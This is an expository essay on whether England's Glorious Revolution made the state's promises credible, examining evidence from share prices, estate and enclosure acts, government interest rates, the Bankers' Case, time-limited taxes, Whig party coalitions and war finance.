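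Later improvements in judges' tenure and pay had much smaller effects on share prices. In 1761 Parliament let judges keep their posts after a monarch's death, and it raised their salaries in 1759, 1779 and 1799. Shares rose 0.3 to 1.3 per cent more than expected around these four events. None of these rises is statistically significant on its own, but all four are in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

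The two large price movements of 1701 are therefore the main evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Parliament was also debating a possible war with France that spring, and prices had become much more volatile by May. One of the changes made on 10 May also made judges harder to remove, by requiring a vote of both houses instead of one. Klerman and Mahoney have sensible reasons for treating the day as a setback for independent judges, but if it was a victory, the fall in prices would count against their theory.

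A rise of 9 per cent also seems large for a promise that would not take effect until Princess Anne died, which turned out to be in 1714. Klerman and Mahoney take the delay to mean that investors valued the reform at about 17 per cent of share prices. But the size of the rise could equally mean that something else was moving the market. Since the companies held a lot of government debt, some of the rise may reflect greater confidence in the government as a borrower rather than safer private property.

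Independent judges may have had drawbacks too. Murrell, in *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600-1800?*, measures the quality of judges' decisions by how often they were later cited, and tests whether secure tenure made them worse. Klerman has warned that economic growth may cause judicial independence, which would explain why the two often occur together in modern countries. The study of 1701 avoids that problem by looking at a few days in one country, but it relies on only four companies.

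### How Parliament rearranged property

Even independent judges could not overrule an Act of Parliament. The Bill of Rights did not limit Parliament's own power to take property or require it to pay for what it took, and Parliament used this power far more after 1688 than before.

Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* attributes this mainly to longer and more regular sessions. Between 1660 and 1685 Parliament sat for an average of 61 working days per session, and kings often ended sessions before bills could pass. After the revolution it met every year, usually for more than 100 days. The number of acts rose from about 25 per session to between 50 and 75 by the early eighteenth century, and eventually to 200. Many of them changed what particular owners could do with particular pieces of land:

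| Type of act | The problem | What the act did |
|---|---|---|
| Estate act | A family settlement stopped the current owner from selling, mortgaging or improving the land | Removed the restriction for one estate |
| Enclosure act | Farmers held scattered strips in shared fields and grazed animals on common land | Merged the strips into compact farms and divided up the common |
| Turnpike act | Nobody had a reason to maintain a road | Let a local trust improve the road and charge tolls |

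Parliament passed 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830. Family settlements were meant to stop a reckless heir from selling the estate, but they could also prevent sensible management. One man inherited land in 1762 under a settlement that gave him no right to cut timber. By 1829 nobody had cut any since, and nearly all the old trees had rotted. An owner could often escape such terms only with the consent of his heir, who might be a child or not yet born. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford wanted to build a dock near London, but his son was dead, so he and his family went to Parliament. It put the property in trust to raise money for the dock, which opened in 1700.

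Enclosure involved more compulsion because it affected whole villages. Parliament at first expected every local landowner to support a petition. By the 1740s it was accepting 90 per cent support, by the 1750s 80 per cent, and later in the century 75 per cent. Lowering the threshold makes approval much more likely. If a village has 20 landowners and each has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all 20 will agree only about 36 per cent of the time, while at least 15 will almost always agree. Requiring unanimity also encourages owners who like the plan to hold out for a bribe.

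Turnpike trusts usually took over existing roads, but they could also force owners to sell land for a new route. By 1840 Britain had 20,000 miles of turnpikes. Moving a ton of goods one mile by road cost about 1.2 shillings in 1700 and 0.7 shillings in 1800, after adjusting for inflation. The trusts could not make a profit, but landowners gained because a better road could raise the income from nearby land by up to a fifth.

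### When taking property is not confiscation

A compulsory purchase at a fair price is not expropriation in the sense used here, because the owner receives full compensation. It also does not deter investment. If the ruler took the mill but paid the investor the 13 he had expected to keep, the investor would have no reason to regret building it, and the next investor would have no reason to stay away.

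It is hard to decide who had property and what it was worth. A landowner who opposed an enclosure lost his strips but got a compact farm in return. A villager who had always grazed a cow on the common, but could not prove a legal right to do so, might get nothing. Works in Progress acknowledges that some people lost ill-defined common rights without adequate compensation, but maintains that enclosure benefited most people. The consent rules don't help to settle this because they counted only landowners, so 80 per cent support for a petition is very weak evidence of what villagers without land thought.

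Taxes also took far more from owners after the revolution than before. *Institutions* puts all government spending at an average of 2.2 per cent of national income between 1600 and 1688, and at more than 10 per cent soon afterwards. The Stuarts' total spending, including what they seized, was therefore small compared with what Parliament took by consent. Owners could plan for a regular tax more easily than for a seizure, but the settlement made them worse off if we judge it only by how much the state left them.

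### Did growth require a state that could override owners?

Works in Progress draws almost the opposite conclusion from these acts to North and Weingast's. It argues that property rights held back early modern Europe because they were too strong and too rigid, and that England grew rich because Parliament could rearrange them. Bottomley gives this argument some support, citing work by Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson as showing that the constitutional changes of 1660 and 1688 led to a dramatic increase in land improvements.

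But the large number of acts doesn't prove that they caused growth. Estate acts clustered around London and the industrialising North West, where changing the use of land was most profitable, so growth must also have created demand for acts. The timing is also a problem, because Parliament passed most of the enclosure acts after 1750. That is closer to the start of the Industrial Revolution, but two generations after the 1688 settlement whose effects the acts are supposed to explain.

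The thesis also has to explain why absolute monarchs, who faced fewer formal limits, were worse at overriding property owners. In 1776 the French minister Turgot tried to replace a patchwork of taxes with a single tax on land, but the Parlement of Paris, a court of nobles, refused to register his edict. Spain's nobles, church and town oligarchs had blocked a similar reform thirty years earlier. Works in Progress argues that continental landowners had no confidence that reform would leave them better off, whereas English landowners controlled the body carrying it out and made sure they gained.

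This reply brings the argument back to credible commitment. A king who wants to abolish a privilege can offer to buy it out, but an owner who doubts that the king will pay will fight the reform even when the offer is generous. English owners could accept compulsion because they trusted Parliament to compensate them, so the power to override property may have depended on a promise not to abuse that power.

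Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022) similarly argues that Britain's elite gradually came to support freer markets, while the French king and nobility were constantly at odds. It quotes the economists Joel Mokyr and John Nye, who credit Britain's success to a regime that promoted uniform rules over old privileges. A privilege is much easier to buy out when its holders expect to profit from what replaces it.

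Property was less safe for people without representation, as we would expect if representation and compensation protected owners. After William defeated James's supporters in Ireland in 1691, his government confiscated many of their estates. The share of Irish land owned by Catholics fell from about 22 per cent in 1688 to about 14 per cent in 1703. William gave much of the confiscated land to his favourites, but in 1700 the English Parliament cancelled most of these grants and arranged to sell the land. The government also seized the estates of Jacobites (supporters of the exiled Stuarts) who rebelled in Britain in 1715 and 1745. In 1784 it returned some Highland estates to the former owners' heirs.

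Forfeiture was a long-standing punishment for treason, so a British landowner in 1745 could keep his estate by not joining the Jacobite rising. The Irish confiscations are harder to defend on those grounds. James had been the lawful king until a few months before the war, and many Irish landowners thought he still was. They lost their land because they backed the losing side in a dispute over who the lawful ruler was.

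The abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire shows even more clearly that compensation went to people with influence. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million for the slave owners, who had powerful friends in both houses. It treated their claim to own other people as property it could not take without payment. The enslaved people, who had lost their freedom and a lifetime of wages, received nothing. Most had to go on working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

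## What government borrowing shows about credibility

A landowner already has his field, but someone who lends to the government has only its promise to pay. The terms on which people lend are therefore fairly direct evidence of whether they believe the promise. North and Weingast consider capital markets one of the few ways to test their theory, and they rely heavily on what happened to the government's debt:

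| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Rate on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | No such loans |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 14% and 8% (1694) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |
| 1740 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

The debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of a year's national income in 1688 to about 40 per cent in 1697, and by 1750 it had reached £78 million. The government did not shrink it through inflation, since prices rose only a little over 20 per cent between 1690 and 1710 and then fell back.

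If lenders remain equally wary, a government has to offer a higher interest rate to borrow much more. The English government borrowed far more while its rate fell, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see it as a much safer borrower. They attribute this partly to new safeguards. Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 by the subscribers to one of these loans, handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default would have damaged the government's means of borrowing. The founders expected the Bank's shares to sell slowly, but investors bought them all within two weeks.

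### What the fall from 14 per cent measures

The early part of the fall is misleading. In March 1694 the government raised one loan at 14 per cent and another, from the Bank's subscribers, at 8 per cent. Lenders can't have changed their minds that much within a month, but the contracts were different. The first loan was a lottery that made payments for sixteen years and never returned the principal. Someone who pays 100 and receives 14 a year for sixteen years earns about 11.6 per cent. An earlier 14 per cent loan, in 1693, consisted mostly of annuities that ended when a named person died. The Bank's subscribers were promised 8 per cent with no end date and a charter to run a bank.

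A more serious weakness is that no rate from before the revolution can be compared with these. North and Weingast report that the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small short-term loans, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long-term at 4 per cent. But nobody had voluntarily lent to the Crown for the long term. The series therefore begins in 1693, five years after James fled, and we can't use the fall in rates from that date to measure how much the revolution itself changed.

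Even a proper series would need interpretation, because an interest rate has several parts. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, breaks it down as

interest rate = safe rate + default premium + liquidity premium.

The safe rate is what lenders could earn from the most reliable borrower. The default premium compensates them for the risk of not being paid, and the liquidity premium for the difficulty of selling the loan. North and Weingast's argument concerns the default premium, but the other two parts of the interest rate could also have fallen. Trading in short-dated securities grew from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. Lenders who could sell more easily would have accepted a lower rate even if they trusted the government no more than before.

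### Rates that stayed high

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) examined British borrowing from 1690 to 1790 and found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution. They attribute this partly to wars and instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch ones, so some of the eventual fall probably came from lower interest rates across Europe. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less, and its debt per head remained below Holland's until about 1780. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

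The political scientist Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that long-term and short-term loans should be considered separately. Using Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, he finds that the long-term rate fell from 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699, while short-term rates fell from about 10 per cent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 per cent. He attributes the high initial rate to the extra return that lenders demand from any new borrower, which shrinks as they gain experience. The annuities probably inflated the 13.5 per cent figure, so the long-term rate may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

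Less constrained governments could borrow at lower rates, and Cox's reply does not resolve this difficulty. According to figures he quotes from the historian Stephan Epstein, France paid 5 per cent and Austria 5 to 6 per cent when the English Crown paid 10. Low rates therefore do not prove that a constitution restrained its ruler, since by that measure Louis XIV would have been more restrained than William III.

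High rates in the 1690s don't prove that lenders distrusted Parliament either. Lenders also had to consider whether the regime would survive, because a restored James II would have had little reason to repay money that William had borrowed to fight him. Suppose lenders would accept 4 per cent from a perfectly safe borrower, and they think there is a one in twenty chance each year that the Stuarts will return and repudiate all the debt. To expect 104 back on average from a one-year loan of 100, they would need a promise of about 109.5, so the government would pay about 9.5 per cent even if everyone trusted Parliament completely.

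There was a real danger that the Jacobites would overthrow the new institutions. Pincus and Robinson count aborted rebellions in 1692, 1694, 1696, 1704, 1708 and 1722, as well as a civil war in 1715. John Wells and Douglas Wills used this danger to test North and Weingast's theory in *Revolution, Restoration, and Debt Repudiation* (2000). If investors valued the new institutions, asset prices should have fallen when an overthrow seemed more likely. Wells and Wills found that the threat did affect prices.

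Comparing prices before and after a threat under the same government avoids the problem of the missing rate from before 1688. The comparison is good evidence that investors thought they would lose if the Stuarts returned. But it doesn't show whether they valued the limits on the Crown or simply held debts that the Stuarts would not honour. Investors in an unconstrained monarchy would also sell its bonds if a rival claimant landed with an army. An invasion scare also raises the expected cost of war, which would lower prices even if nobody expected the invaders to win.

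### Cheap credit before the revolution

North and Weingast thought greater trust in the government also helped private borrowers. They cite research in which private interest rates roughly followed the government's down, but they acknowledge that the data are sketchy for the early eighteenth century and almost nonexistent before 1688.

Sussman has since filled part of the gap with the accounts of the Corporation of London, which governed the City. Between 1638 and 1683 the Corporation borrowed nearly £920,000 from about 1,200 people, in 2,184 loans secured only by its reputation. Its average interest rate fell from about 7.5 per cent in 1640 to 4 per cent in 1681, roughly what Amsterdam was paying. The national government did not borrow at 4 per cent until the 1720s.

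London therefore had cheap credit under Charles II, but his government did not benefit from it. In the 1670s, debts he had defaulted on traded at prices that implied a return of about 15 per cent. This large gap supports North and Weingast's view that lenders distrusted the Crown in particular. It also counts against the claim that it took the revolution to make lending in general safe.

The City's record also shows that a low interest rate does not prove that a borrower is reliable, because the rate reflects what lenders expect, and they can be wrong. In 1683, two years after borrowing at 4 per cent, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt.

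Private borrowers had cheap credit in the 1680s, paying an average of 4.55 per cent at Child's Bank. Quinn (2001), in *The Glorious Revolution's Effect on English Private Finance*, suggests that rates there rose after the revolution partly because the government could borrow more during the war of the 1690s, which "crowded out" private borrowers competing for the same savings. He also finds that the default premium on government debt appears to have fallen.

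His finding is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the revolution helped private investors than against the claim that it made the government a better borrower. A merchant whose loan became more expensive might have preferred a government that lenders didn't trust. But the evidence comes from the customers of one bank, and the law limited interest on private loans to 6 per cent. A banker who wanted to charge a customer 8 per cent would have had to refuse the loan or find a way around the law, so the recorded rates probably understate the risk of lending to risky customers.

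The Corporation's accounts also allow a small comparison between borrowing on reputation and borrowing against a formal guarantee. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament assigned a tax on coal to the rebuilding of London. In 1672 and 1673 the City borrowed more than £60,000 against this tax and more than £60,000 on its reputation alone. During the first year, soon after the king's default, the secured loans carried interest about half a percentage point lower. The true difference may have been larger, since the unsecured loans were already at the legal maximum of 6 per cent. The gap then shrank and disappeared. Sussman concludes that reputation may be as good as collateral in normal times, but that investors want a firmer commitment in a crisis. This fits North and Weingast's view that institutions matter most when reputation is under strain.

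### When lenders refuse at any rate

Pincus and Robinson think this dispute over interest rates is a "red herring". They argue that lenders dealt with the Stuarts through *credit rationing*, which means refusing to lend more to a doubtful borrower at any interest rate. To see why lenders might do this, suppose that defaulting would cost a king 110. He will repay a one-year loan if he owes no more than that. If lenders want 10 per cent interest, they can safely lend him 100.

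Suppose he asks for more and offers 20 per cent. Even the original 100 would no longer be safe, because he would owe 120 and would do better to default. The higher rate, meant to compensate lenders for the risk of default, would increase that risk. So they keep the rate at 10 per cent and refuse to lend more than 100. If a revolution then raises the cost of default to 1,100, they will lend him 1,000, ten times as much as before, at the same rate.

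On this reasoning, we should look at how much lenders were willing to lend. Cox reports that England had no long-term funded debt, meaning debt with a tax set aside to pay it, between 1600 and 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. He adds that we see interest rates only on loans that a government accepts. If lenders had demanded 25 per cent from Charles II for a ten-year loan and he had declined, the accounts would have no record of that rate.

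This is a good defence of the view that 1688 mattered, but it means giving up half of North and Weingast's original evidence. If the initial failure of rates to fall isn't evidence against that view, their later fall to 3 per cent can't be strong evidence for it. Cox, more moderately, thinks lenders respond to the risk of default mainly by limiting how much they lend and partly by raising the rate, so the rate is still some evidence of that risk.

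The amount of debt is also an imperfect measure of trust. William fought a much more expensive war than Charles had, so he wanted to borrow more. Cox tries to allow for this by including two years of peace, 1699–1700. New loans authorised by Parliament were worth about 5 per cent of the Crown's annual income under Charles, 75 per cent at the start of William's reign and still 46 per cent in those peace years, so war clearly doesn't explain the whole rise. But the figures leave out loans that Parliament didn't authorise, so part of the rise comes from Parliament's larger role in borrowing rather than from lenders' greater willingness to lend.

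The government could also afford to borrow more. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. Debt grew even faster, from about two-thirds of a year's taxes to roughly three years' worth, so higher income explains a good part of the increase but not all of it.

Some lenders may also have refused Charles because they feared Parliament. In the early 1680s the House of Commons resolved to treat anyone who lent to the Crown without its authority as an enemy. Even a banker who expected the king to repay in full would have had a reason not to lend.

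Rulers who faced little restraint from a parliament could also build up large debts. Castile's long-term debt grew from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, while the Crown's revenue grew about fifteenfold. North and Weingast themselves cite early modern Spain as a state without effective limits. Cox argues that lenders wanted a borrower who could raise new taxes if the old ones fell short. Continental monarchs could often do this on their own, but the English king needed Parliament. A large debt is therefore better evidence that lenders thought the government could pay than that they thought anything would stop it from confiscating property.

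### How the new government treated an old default

The Stop of the Exchequer, Charles II's default of 1672, is a more direct test. The goldsmith-bankers who had lent to him had used their customers' deposits, so the loss spread well beyond a few rich men. When the debts were later divided among individual creditors, the average holding was £475, and about one creditor in seven was a woman.

According to Cox, when Charles repudiated loans, he spared those that Parliament had authorised. Lenders could have learned from this, sixteen years before the revolution, that Parliament's backing made royal debt safer. The revolution may have mattered to them mainly because it extended that backing to far more loans.

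In 1677 the Crown began paying the bankers 6 per cent interest instead of repaying their money, but soon fell behind again. Much of the interest was still unpaid when William took the throne. His government had not caused the default and could have won goodwill by settling it. Instead, the bankers had to sue, in what became known as the Bankers' Case. The Court of Exchequer ruled in their favour. In 1696 Lord Somers, one of William's leading ministers, reversed the ruling on the ground that the bankers had used the wrong procedure. The House of Lords restored it in 1700.

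The bankers had now beaten the Crown in court, but they still did not get their money, because Parliament controlled the revenue. In 1701 Parliament decided to pay them 3 per cent, half the promised rate, from the end of 1705, and kept the right to cancel the debt by repaying half the principal. The finance scholar Moshe Milevsky, whom Sussman cites, estimates that someone who held the debt from 1672 to 1706 earned around 1 per cent a year.

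North and Weingast could fairly reply that this was a Stuart debt that Parliament had never promised to pay, so the case is little evidence of how Parliament would treat its own loans. But it does count against the idea that the new regime was generally committed to honouring property claims against the state. The bankers had a valid claim, upheld by independent judges, and Parliament still imposed a loss of about half.

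The government also struggled to keep some promises it made after 1688. The taxes set aside for several loans brought in too little to pay the lenders, and in 1698 the government created a separate fund to cover such shortfalls. Anne Murphy, the historian who sees no gain in credibility after 1688, examined the public reaction to such failures in *Demanding 'Credible Commitment'* (2013). In her account, creditors had to watch the government and press it for payment, rather than rely on the new constitution alone to secure its commitments.

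Historians have also reconsidered the Exchequer Bills, a form of government paper that circulated successfully during the financial crisis of 1696–97. Earlier writers took this success as proof that investors had come to trust parliamentary finance. Graham's *Credit, credibility, commitment and the circulation of Exchequer Bills* tests that reading against the private letters of the officials involved. Unlike a loan's interest rate or amount, such letters can show whether it succeeded because investors trusted the institutions or because officials worked hard behind the scenes to place it.

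Murphy's evidence weakens the claim that the settlement made default unattractive from the start. But pressure from creditors could help make the government keep its promises, if they could press a body with the power to raise the money. James I's lenders of 1617 had no such body to turn to, and they waited eleven years for the debt to be settled in land. The lenders of the 1690s could complain to the Parliament that set the taxes, and many of its members and voters had lent money too.

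## What held the Crown to its promises after 1688

Lenders could press Parliament for payment only because Parliament now controlled the government's money, which the Crown had spent most of the seventeenth century trying to prevent. William III liked parliamentary control little more than the Stuarts had. He was James II's nephew, and he had come to power in the Netherlands in 1672 amid riots against its republican leaders. Yet he gave up powers that James had fought to keep. Different historians attribute this to new constitutional rules, the strength of the Whig party or the cost of war with France.

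How much England's example helps resolve the dilemma depends on what restrained the Crown. If written rules did, another country could copy them. If the restraint came from the party in power, it might end at the next election. If it came from the Crown's need for money, a ruler who found another source of income would escape it.

### A settlement with few new rules

Pincus and Robinson compared North and Weingast's list of reforms with earlier law and found precedents for most of them. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments "ought to be held frequently", while a fourteenth-century law of Edward III had called for one every year. Parliament had put a clause on financial oversight into a tax act of 1624, set up a Committee of Accounts in 1644 and made Charles II accept a similar body in 1667. When the Declaration condemned special royal courts, it restated the law of 1641.

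Even the threat to remove a bad king was old, since Parliament had beheaded Charles I forty years earlier. Pincus and Robinson also ask why nobody rebelled when William vetoed bills, or suspended Parliament to stop it passing laws he disliked. This objection is weaker than the others, because William had a legal right to veto bills and his vetoes did not break the settlement. But Pincus and Robinson are right that the settlement did not define which offences would justify a revolt, and that it gave Parliament no way to assemble if the king failed to call it.

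The Crown's behaviour nevertheless changed. In 1678 Parliament had failed to push Charles II into war with France, but in 1689 it pressed William to go to war before he wanted to, and he gave way. In the same year a judge ruled in *Nightingale v. Bridges* that only Parliament could create monopolies in overseas trade. William did not remove the judge, though Charles II and James II had removed judges whose decisions they disliked.

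Pincus and Robinson conclude that power had shifted to Parliament in practice, though the law had changed little. If they are right, a country would gain little by copying the Declaration of Rights, because earlier English kings had evaded many of the same rules.

### Taxes that ran out

Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that many of the rules were old but thinks both sides of the debate overlooked the important new ones. The Bill of Rights made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it, which no earlier statute had done. Parliament then began granting taxes for short periods. Charles II and James II had received the main customs duties for life, but William received them for two terms of six months, then for one year, four years and five years.

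A time limit on taxes changes who has to act. If a king has an income for life, Parliament must find a way to take it back, but if his taxes are about to lapse, he loses the money unless Parliament renews them. A time limit is also easy to check, which helps people who have to enforce a rule together. If a customs officer demanded duties the day after they expired, every merchant in the port would know he was breaking the law.

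Cox measures Parliament's hold over a king by the value today of the income it could cut off, as a share of his total income. Let P be the king's permanent income, T the income that expires in n years, and r the rate at which he discounts the future. The share is then

T/(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T).

Suppose a king has an income of 100 a year and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If 15 of that income expires in eight years, he stands to lose about 7 per cent of the present value of his income. If 76 could lapse within a year, he stands to lose about 69 per cent. Cox estimates this share at 7 per cent for James II and 69 per cent for William and Mary.

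The second figure is high partly because William was collecting heavy war taxes that he would not have needed in peacetime. Pincus and Robinson also argue that he made himself poor by letting Parliament abolish the Hearth Tax, a tax on fireplaces that had brought James £200,000 a year. But keeping the tax would still have left him dependent on Parliament. Cox puts his permanent income at about £0.7 million out of £2.9 million, and another £200,000 would have lowered Parliament's share only from 69 to about 65 per cent.

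### Punishing ministers instead of kings

Parliament could not easily carry out a threat to cut off the king's money during a war, because the army might lose. Removing the king was more dangerous still. Cox argues that Parliament gradually developed a cheaper threat, called *ministerial responsibility*, which worked in four steps:

1. Parliament wrote into a tax act what the Crown could spend the money on.
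2. It audited the accounts to see whether the Crown had done so.
3. It held a minister responsible for everything the king did, and the minister could not excuse himself by saying that the king had ordered it.
4. If the Commons censured the minister, the king had to dismiss him or risk losing his next grant of taxes.

The poet John Dryden had already written in 1681 that a king who must always act on advice "can neither do wrong nor right, nor indeed anything".

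Ministerial responsibility also dealt with the problem that the Crown could evade outright bans. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the opening chapter of Cox's later book, argues that a legal commitment is only as strong as its weakest link. Since 1285 only Parliament had been able to authorise new common-law writs, the documents that people bought to start a lawsuit, but the Crown got around this by creating separate courts of its own. A king could also keep to the letter of a promise while making it worth less, as James I did when he flooded the market with baronetcies. Parliament could not foresee every such trick, but it could control the ministers on whose advice the king acted. For example, it never abolished the king's right to borrow, but he could no longer use that right against its wishes.

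Cox uses a similar argument to explain why the earlier precedents had achieved so little. The king had several ways to escape Parliament and needed only one of them to work, so Parliament had to block them all:

| How a king could escape | What Parliament did after 1688 |
|---|---|
| Crush Parliament with an army | Made a standing army illegal without its consent |
| Live without Parliament's money | Put time limits on taxes |
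| Fill Parliament with his supporters | Reversed the judgment that had cost London its charter, and later restricted members who held Crown offices |

If each of these barriers had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only about 51 per cent of the time. Making one perfect would raise this to 64 per cent, but raising each to 95 per cent would bring it to about 86 per cent. Sensible reforms could therefore fail repeatedly when made one at a time but succeed when several were made together, even if none was entirely new.

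This is a good answer to the objection about precedents, but it depends on a generous definition of the settlement. Cox includes changes made as late as 1706 and admits that counting ministerial responsibility among them is unconventional. By then England had been through seventeen years of party conflict and almost constant war, so the later rules may have resulted from those pressures rather than being a separate explanation. The time limits on taxes are better evidence for his view because Parliament imposed them immediately. Whigs and Tories both supported them throughout, so they did not depend on which party won an election.

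### The party of the lenders

The time limits restrained the king but could not stop Parliament from defaulting. Most of its members were landowners, who might have gained from a default because it would have let the government cut land taxes. The political scientist David Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, therefore argues that adding veto players is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect lenders. A single assembly will repay lenders if they control it, but two chambers may both vote to default if they are full of landowners.

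He argues that a Parliament of landowners repaid its lenders because the lenders belonged to a wider Whig coalition. Suppose Parliament has 20 lenders and 80 landowners who would prefer a default. On the debt alone, the lenders lose by 80 to 20. But suppose 35 of the landowners also want war with France and toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, and the lenders will support them on both issues if they vote to repay the debt. If those 35 care more about the war and toleration than about lower taxes, repayment wins by 55 to 45.

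The bargain has its own commitment problem, since the landowners could accept the lenders' votes on the war and then default anyway. Stasavage thinks the Whigs avoided this because their leaders had ways of making members vote together.

Veto players also give lenders little protection when the tax assigned to a loan brings in too little money. Paying the lenders then requires a new tax, so any body that can block the tax can cause a default. Cox makes the same point, and therefore disagrees with North and Weingast about what Parliament gained. He argues that it gained a veto over new borrowing by the king but could not gain a dependable veto over default.

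Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, tested whether lenders' trust depended on the constitution or on the Whigs holding power. Breaks in the government's borrowing costs and in the Bank of England's share price fit the party explanation. Changes in the size of the Whig majority in the Commons explained the government's credibility better than either political stability alone or a single improvement in 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began. He concluded that the Revolution may have started the improvement in public credit, but that the improvement became secure only under this "Whig Supremacy".

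Whig majorities probably also made a Stuart restoration less likely, which complicates this test. Lenders had reason to fear a restoration even if they trusted both parties to repay them, so some of their apparent trust in the Whigs may have been relief about the succession.

The crisis of 1710 suggests that the party in office mattered too. When the Tories took office, Whig financiers refused to lend to the government and set off an international financial crisis. According to Pincus and Robinson, investors and foreign governments learned to fear sharp policy changes after every election. This counts against North and Weingast's claim that the Revolution made government more predictable. But the financiers may have wanted to damage their opponents as well as protect their money. The Tory government did not repudiate the debt, and in 1711 it created the South Sea Company, which became one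 of the government's largest lenders.

Cox's later work explains the high cost of borrowing before 1715 differently. In *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, he argues that lenders believed the government was legally bound to its promises, but that many of those promises were not worth much. Let c be the chance that the government cannot change the terms of a loan on its own. A lender will then pay at most

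c × (value if the government is bound) + (1 − c) × (value if it is free).

Suppose a loan promises 100, but the tax behind it will bring in only 60. The lender expects 60 from a government that is bound by the terms and 20 from one that is free to change them. If a constitutional reform raises the probability that the government is bound from 0.2 to 0.9, the loan's value doubles from 28 to 56, but it still sells for little more than half what it promises. On this account, prices recovered once Parliament backed almost all its loans with adequate taxes, which it refused to do until it controlled how the Crown spent the money.

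This would explain high borrowing costs even if lenders did not distrust the Tories. Cox supports this explanation by noting that the government reliably repaid the loans that had better funding and a prior claim on the revenue. The explanation accounts less well for why credibility rose and fell with the size of the Whig majority, unless Whig parliaments were also more willing to vote the taxes that the loans required.

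Pincus and Robinson think the Whigs mattered for more than the debt. The party wanted a large state that would fight France on land, support manufacturing and borrow through the Bank of England. The Tories wanted a cheaper war at sea and a much smaller state. William agreed with the Tories on most questions, but only the Whigs would pay for the war he considered most important. On this reading, the Whigs wanted to take over the state that James had tried to build and run it in their own interests, rather than weaken it.

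North and Weingast count Parliament's audits among the new checks on the Crown, but from 1691 the Tories increasingly used them to hold down war spending. In 1693 the Tories also introduced a bill requiring an election at least every three years, because they thought members who regularly faced voters would refuse new taxes.

Audits declined sharply after 1714. Cox attributes this to the Whig Supremacy, since a dominant party has little reason to investigate its own ministers. Lenders therefore felt safest while one of Parliament's main checks was weakened, which is easier to explain if they trusted the people in power than if they relied on the checks. In his 2003 book, Stasavage concludes that the growth of the Whig party did as much as constitutional change to improve the government's access to finance.

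This would mean that lenders were safe because their allies controlled the strong state. Such protection can work very well, but only for people whose allies are in power.

### War and the tax collectors

By Hodgson's count, Britain was at war with at least one other major power for 45 of the 75 years between 1688 and 1763. The historian John Brewer, whose figures Pincus and Robinson use, estimated that England had an average of more than 115,000 men under arms during its first war against Louis XIV, from 1688 to 1697. Military spending averaged almost £5.5 million a year, about 74 per cent of the state's budget.

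The government needed more officials to collect this money. The full-time staff of the customs, the excise, the post office and the Treasury more than doubled between 1690 and the 1720s, according to Brewer's counts, which Hodgson uses. The excise, a tax on domestically produced goods such as beer, required officials who could inspect producers all over the country, so it was a good example of what Mann calls infrastructural power. Customs and excise together supplied most of the revenue. Taxes more than doubled as a share of national income after the Revolution, according to figures from the economic historian Patrick O'Brien that Hodgson also uses.

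O'Brien thinks the important reforms were more technical than political. They began during the Civil War and accumulated slowly under Charles II, and by 1660 parliamentary taxes had replaced the revenues that kings once collected by prerogative. If he is right, lenders may have trusted the government after 1688 mainly because it had become good at collecting taxes. That would explain little about what restrained it, since an absolute monarch can also have an efficient tax office.

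But better administration alone did not make Charles II much richer. Cox points out that tax receipts drifted downwards between 1665 and 1685 despite many improvements in collection. William had the technical knowledge to borrow for the long term, as the Dutch had been doing for decades, but he had no long-term national debt until 1693 because he refused to let Parliament control new borrowing. He gave in when he badly needed money for the war and another deadline for his customs revenue was approaching.

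War helped Parliament win control of borrowing, but it could not have done so everywhere. As Pincus and Robinson note, Louis XIV fought the same wars without giving up much of his authority. War makes any ruler need money, but that need gives a parliament power only if the ruler cannot raise the money without its consent.

Parliament also went on meeting every year in peacetime, partly because of the Mutiny Act, which it passed in 1689 to deal with rebellious Scottish troops still loyal to James. The act let the king keep an army for only one year at a time, so Parliament had to keep renewing it, which according to Hodgson it did every year until 1879. The act therefore limited the Crown long after the emergency it was designed for, whether or not anyone had intended this.

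Hodgson accepts that the agreement between king and Parliament in 1689 was essential, but he thinks it mattered because it let them pay for wars together. The new financial system they built for this made it easier to buy and sell debts. An act of 1704, for example, gave legal force to the sale of promissory notes, which are written promises to pay. As chances to borrow and invest improved, landowners had more reason to remove the old restrictions on their estates so they could borrow against the land. The steam engine makers Boulton and Watt later mortgaged land and other assets to finance their business.

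Hodgson argues that Britain's growth owed less to limits on confiscation than to a state strong enough to tax, borrow and enforce new kinds of contract. He calls this a hypothesis because there are few figures on how much people borrowed against land. His argument doesn't explain why the stronger state left most investors alone. The time limits on taxes and the army better explain the king's restraint, and the influence of lenders and their allies better explains Parliament's.

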